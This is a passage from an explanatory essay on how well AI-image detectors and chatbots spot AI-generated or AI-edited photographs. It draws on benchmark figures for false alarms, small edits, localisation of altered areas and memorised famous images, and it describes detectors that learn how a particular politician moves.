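A more recent benchmark, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has enough real photographs to put numbers into this formula. It tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The best detector overall was Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash, which caught 60 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.57 per cent of the photographs.

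Suppose a feed contains 100,000 pictures, and 1 per cent of them are fake. Gemini would catch 600 of the 1,000 fakes, but it would also flag about 1,554 of the 99,000 real pictures. A network that labelled all 2,154 flagged pictures as fake would therefore mislabel about 72 per cent of them.

The Purdue test included too few real pictures to show what share of the pictures GPT-5 flags would be fake. The share would be 100 per cent if GPT-5 raised no false alarms, but only about 8 per cent if its false-alarm rate were 9 per cent, which the test's 32 real pictures cannot rule out.

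The same detector is far more useful to a fact-checker. If half the pictures that readers send in are fake, 97 per cent of the pictures Gemini flags will be fake, though it will still miss four fakes in ten. Detectors are therefore much better suited to checking pictures that are already under suspicion than to automatically labelling everything people post.

Some popular tools raise far more false alarms. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* and found that, overall, the tools labelled authentic images AI-generated 13.33 per cent of the time. One did so 40 per cent of the time. A politician who wants to dismiss a genuine photograph can exploit the liar's dividend without altering the picture, by trying a few tools and publishing a result that labels it AI-generated.

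### How much of the picture has to change

When a forger alters only Marsh's mouth, perhaps 1 per cent of the photograph is synthetic. Researchers began to study partly altered images on a large scale in 2024. *Semi-Truths* (2024) contains 1,472,700 AI-altered images and records how much each edit changed and which method produced it. Detectors differed in their sensitivity to the size of the change and the editing method, so a high score on wholly generated pictures was a poor guide to their performance on edited ones.

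Pandolfini and colleagues later measured how the size of an edit affects detection. They tested three detectors, all trained on fully synthetic images, on about 337,000 partly altered pictures and 31,000 real ones. When the edit covered less than 5 per cent of the picture, all three performed close to chance. They did much better above 20 per cent. The best detector, which used features from a large network called DINOv3, needed an edit covering about 65 per cent of the picture to do as well as it did on fully generated ones. Marsh's grin covers far less than that. The detectors also shrank each picture to a fixed size before analysing it, which leaves very few pixels of a small edit.

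The detector's performance also varied with the editing program. The DINOv3 detector had an AUC of 88 per cent on edits by LaMa, an older program that fills in a masked area, but only 41 to 45 per cent on edits by Adobe Firefly and the Flux models. The LaMa edits covered 56.4 per cent of the picture on average and the others only 5.5 per cent, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better editors from that of smaller edits. Compression, which often makes other forensic methods less reliable, made almost no difference, probably because the training pictures had been compressed several times.

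Many AI editors compress the whole photograph into a code and then decode it, even to change one corner. A forger who alters only a person's expression therefore leaves faint traces across the rest of the image too, which gives detectors more evidence. But *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* found that many detectors respond to the re-encoding and not to the edit, and that one flagged 91 per cent of real photographs that the researchers had re-encoded without editing. Such a detector would flag a press photograph after an AI tool had removed some dust from it just as readily as one with a forged expression.

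The traces also vary from one editor to another. The DINOv3 detector had AUCs of 96 and 92 per cent on pictures that two versions of Stable Diffusion had completely regenerated, but 52 per cent on a newer collection made largely with Flux models. Whole-picture traces seem to help mainly when the detector has learned them from the same editor or a similar one.

### Maps of the altered region

Localisation works best when the editor pastes the new area into the untouched photograph, because the noise then changes abruptly at the join. *TGIF* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) compared pasted edits with edits that regenerate the whole picture, using a collection of about 75,000 pictures. Localisation tools could find the pasted edits but failed on the regenerated pictures. Detectors for synthetic images could sometimes identify a regenerated picture as fake, but they couldn't show which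 part had changed.

Two years later, *TGIF2* (2026) found the same division with newer editors. It also tested altered areas of random shape, and the results suggest that two leading tools, MMFusion and TruFor, partly follow the outlines of objects. Such a tool might find a weapon added to Marsh's hand but miss a patch of darker skin with no clear edge.

Edits made from typed instructions are even harder to locate, because the user never marks an area to change. *LocateEdit-Bench* (2026) collected 231,000 such edits from four editors and found that existing localisation tools did much worse on them. In a newer benchmark, *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026), the same editor replaces the same object in each photograph twice, once with something plausible and once with something out of place. A tool that finds only the out-of-place replacement is detecting strangeness instead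 of alteration. People have a similar weakness, as the eye-tracking experiment with the dog, the cat and the toaster showed, and a sensible forger will choose the plausible version.

### Comparing an edit with its original

When investigators have the original of a within-scene edit, software can line up the two versions and subtract one from the other. If the editor re-encoded the picture, small differences will appear everywhere, but the differences in the edited area, such as a grin, will be much larger. Reporters who compared the two pictures of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest did not need software. A comparison shows what changed but not which version came first, so the reporters also needed the earlier post of the original.

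Yu and colleagues point out that people may not learn of a small edit until days after publication, when a reporter finds the source photograph or the person who made the edit explains it, and by then the vote may be over.

The collection includes 20 circulating edits, each paired with its original. A detector gets a pair right only if it flags the edit and accepts the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 8 of the 20, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 was next with 7. No detector that relied on visual features alone got more than 5. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront and submitted the edited version as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems judged both versions correctly. In another, someone had added luxury clothing and logos to a photograph of Australian ministers, and 22 systems accepted the edited version as real.

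Twenty pairs are too few to rank the detectors precisely, but the overall result fits the larger experiments on small edits. A detector might still help if it scored the edit higher than the original, even when both scores fell on the same side of the threshold. Three detectors scored the edit higher in 14 of the 20 pairs. Random guessing would give about 10, and would give 14 or more about 6 per cent of the time, so even this modest success may be due to chance.

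### Models that recall the famous version

The original of a famous photograph was probably in a large model's training data, so the model might be able to check a copy against what it learned. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with historical photographs, film stills, paintings and other well-known images, using 1,507 versions altered with an AI editor and 474 originals for comparison. In 1,359 of the altered images, the edit contradicts exactly one fact that anyone can check. For example, one puts George Orwell, who died in 1950, at the 1986 World Cup final. The other 148 are controls with a similar edit that contradicts nothing, such as a different unnamed bystander. Two detectors that rely only on traces in the pixels did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 57.7 and 53.8 per cent.

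The researchers replaced a public figure's face with an invented one in 132 pictures and asked 36 models who was in each photograph. Kimi K3 named the original person in 62.1 per cent of its answers, and the worst model did so in 72.7 per cent. Failure to detect the changed face does not fully explain these errors. When shown the new face alone, Kimi K3 often rejected it correctly, but in 63.6 per cent of those cases it still judged the full photograph authentic.

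The main score counts an altered picture as detected only if the model identifies the person or thing that changed, or the fact contradicted by the edit, so a model cannot score well by calling everything fake. When the models were prompted to check the people, objects and period against their background knowledge, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 55.1 per cent and the next best model scored 36.0. Another language model graded the explanations, so small differences between models mean little.

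Models seem to be worse at checking a picture when they recognise it. Adding a caption with the true event and date did not help, but when the researchers also cropped the picture to remove the famous composition, all 21 models in that part of the test identified what was wrong more often. The crop left the altered area unchanged, which is good evidence that the models had been relying on the remembered picture.

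The photograph of Marsh is not famous, so a model has no remembered version to compare it with. It also has no fact that would expose the edit, because no reference work records that Marsh kept a straight face at a memorial. The controls are therefore the closest comparison. Without the special prompt, Gemini could identify what had changed in only 0.7 per cent of them, compared with 79.2 per cent for objects that did not belong in the scene and 27.5 per cent for people who could not have been there, such as a dead novelist at a football match.

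### Asking a chatbot

Many voters will ask a chatbot whether an image or recording is real instead of buying a forensic tool. The Brennan Center's researchers tested chatbots on the false election pictures, recordings and videos they had made with AI tools. Ahmed reports that most chatbots got the answer wrong, even about images they had generated themselves. The chatbots still failed when the researchers tested them again after California's labelling law took effect.

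News reporters have also found that chatbots can fail to recognise fake images they generated themselves. In the Philippines, people asked a chatbot about a viral image of a lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal, and it failed to detect that the image was fake, although it had generated it, according to Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) of the news agency AFP. AFP also traced a protest picture to Google's Gemini, but both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot identified it as genuine, according to Space Daily.

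Being able to generate convincing pictures does not help a chatbot recognise generated ones, and it does not normally keep a searchable record of the pictures it has made for other people. A company can fix much of this for its own pictures by connecting the chatbot to its watermark detector, as Google did with the Gemini chatbot that checked the altered picture of James Talarico. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) found that three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's own ChatGPT, failed to recognise videos from OpenAI's Sora in 78 to 95 per cent of prompts when the videos had no watermark.

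Chatbots have trouble with real photographs too. Space Daily reports that the Tow Center tested seven chatbots on ten pictures by photojournalists, and all seven failed to identify correctly where the pictures came from. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* notes that AI companies were not advertising these visual tools for fact-checking, though publicity about the tools' ability to reason about images may have encouraged people to try it.

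These failures seem to conflict with GPT-5's AUC of 96.63 per cent in the Purdue test, probably because the two kinds of test use different pictures. Most of the Purdue fakes dated from 2023 and 2024, and many were memes or well-known fakes that fact-checkers had already written about. Lin and colleagues suggest that the paid models did well partly because they could recognise such pictures from their training data or find the fact-checks online. The Brennan Center's pictures were new, so no fact-checks of them existed. Testing on new pictures matters more for voters, because a new fake does much of its damage before anyone has written about it.

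Yu and colleagues found more direct evidence that chatbot models rely on what surrounds a picture. They tested 126 fakes that had circulated inside posts or screenshots, comparing the full image with a version cropped to the picture itself. Cropping lowered the share of fakes that general-purpose models caught by 12.8 percentage points on average. The share fell by 44.8 points on 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, but hardly changed on 35 posts where it removed neither. Kimi K3 correctly labelled a cropped picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake, partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 judged the same picture real because the light and terrain looked right.

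When a chatbot uses context to check a picture, its verdict may depend more on the caption than on the pixels. Using context is sensible, and human fact-checkers do it all the time, but if a forger posts the picture of the grinning Marsh with a caption that correctly names the memorial and its date, the chatbot will find no error in the caption.

### Learning how one politician moves

A detector can also specialise in one person. Shruti Agarwal, Hany Farid and colleagues, in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), built detectors for five American politicians, among them Barack Obama and Elizabeth Warren. They used software to track 20 features of the face and head, such as a raised eyebrow, a turn of the head or the distance between the lips, through ten-second clips of genuine video. For each pair of features $X$ and $Y$, they calculated how closely the two moved together:

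$$r_{XY} = \frac{\sum_t (X_t - \bar X)(Y_t - \bar Y)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (X_t - \bar X)^2 \,\sum_t (Y_t - \bar Y)^2}}$$

Here $X_t$ is the value of a feature in frame $t$, and $\bar X$ is its average over the clip. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so 190 numbers describe how the politician moves while speaking in each clip. The detector learns the normal range from real footage alone and flags clips that fall outside it. An impersonator or a face swap can copy a politician's looks without copying these movement habits. Because the training needs no fakes, a new generator does not automatically make the detector obsolete.

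The method cannot work on a photograph. With only one frame, every feature equals its own average, so the top and bottom of the correlation fraction are both zero and the correlation cannot be calculated. A still picture retains only fixed features, such as the shape of the face, and an edit that preserves identity well leaves those unchanged. Face recognition software would correctly identify the woman grinning at the podium as Marsh.

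Even for video, the method works best for famous people. It needs hours of footage of the person speaking in similar settings, because people move differently when they read a prepared speech than when they answer questions in a corridor. Presidents and party leaders have that much footage online, but a county clerk may have only a few minutes from a council meeting. If someone filmed the flood memorial, though, even a short clip would be enough to check the photograph, because a reporter could find the moment it was taken and look at Marsh's mouth.
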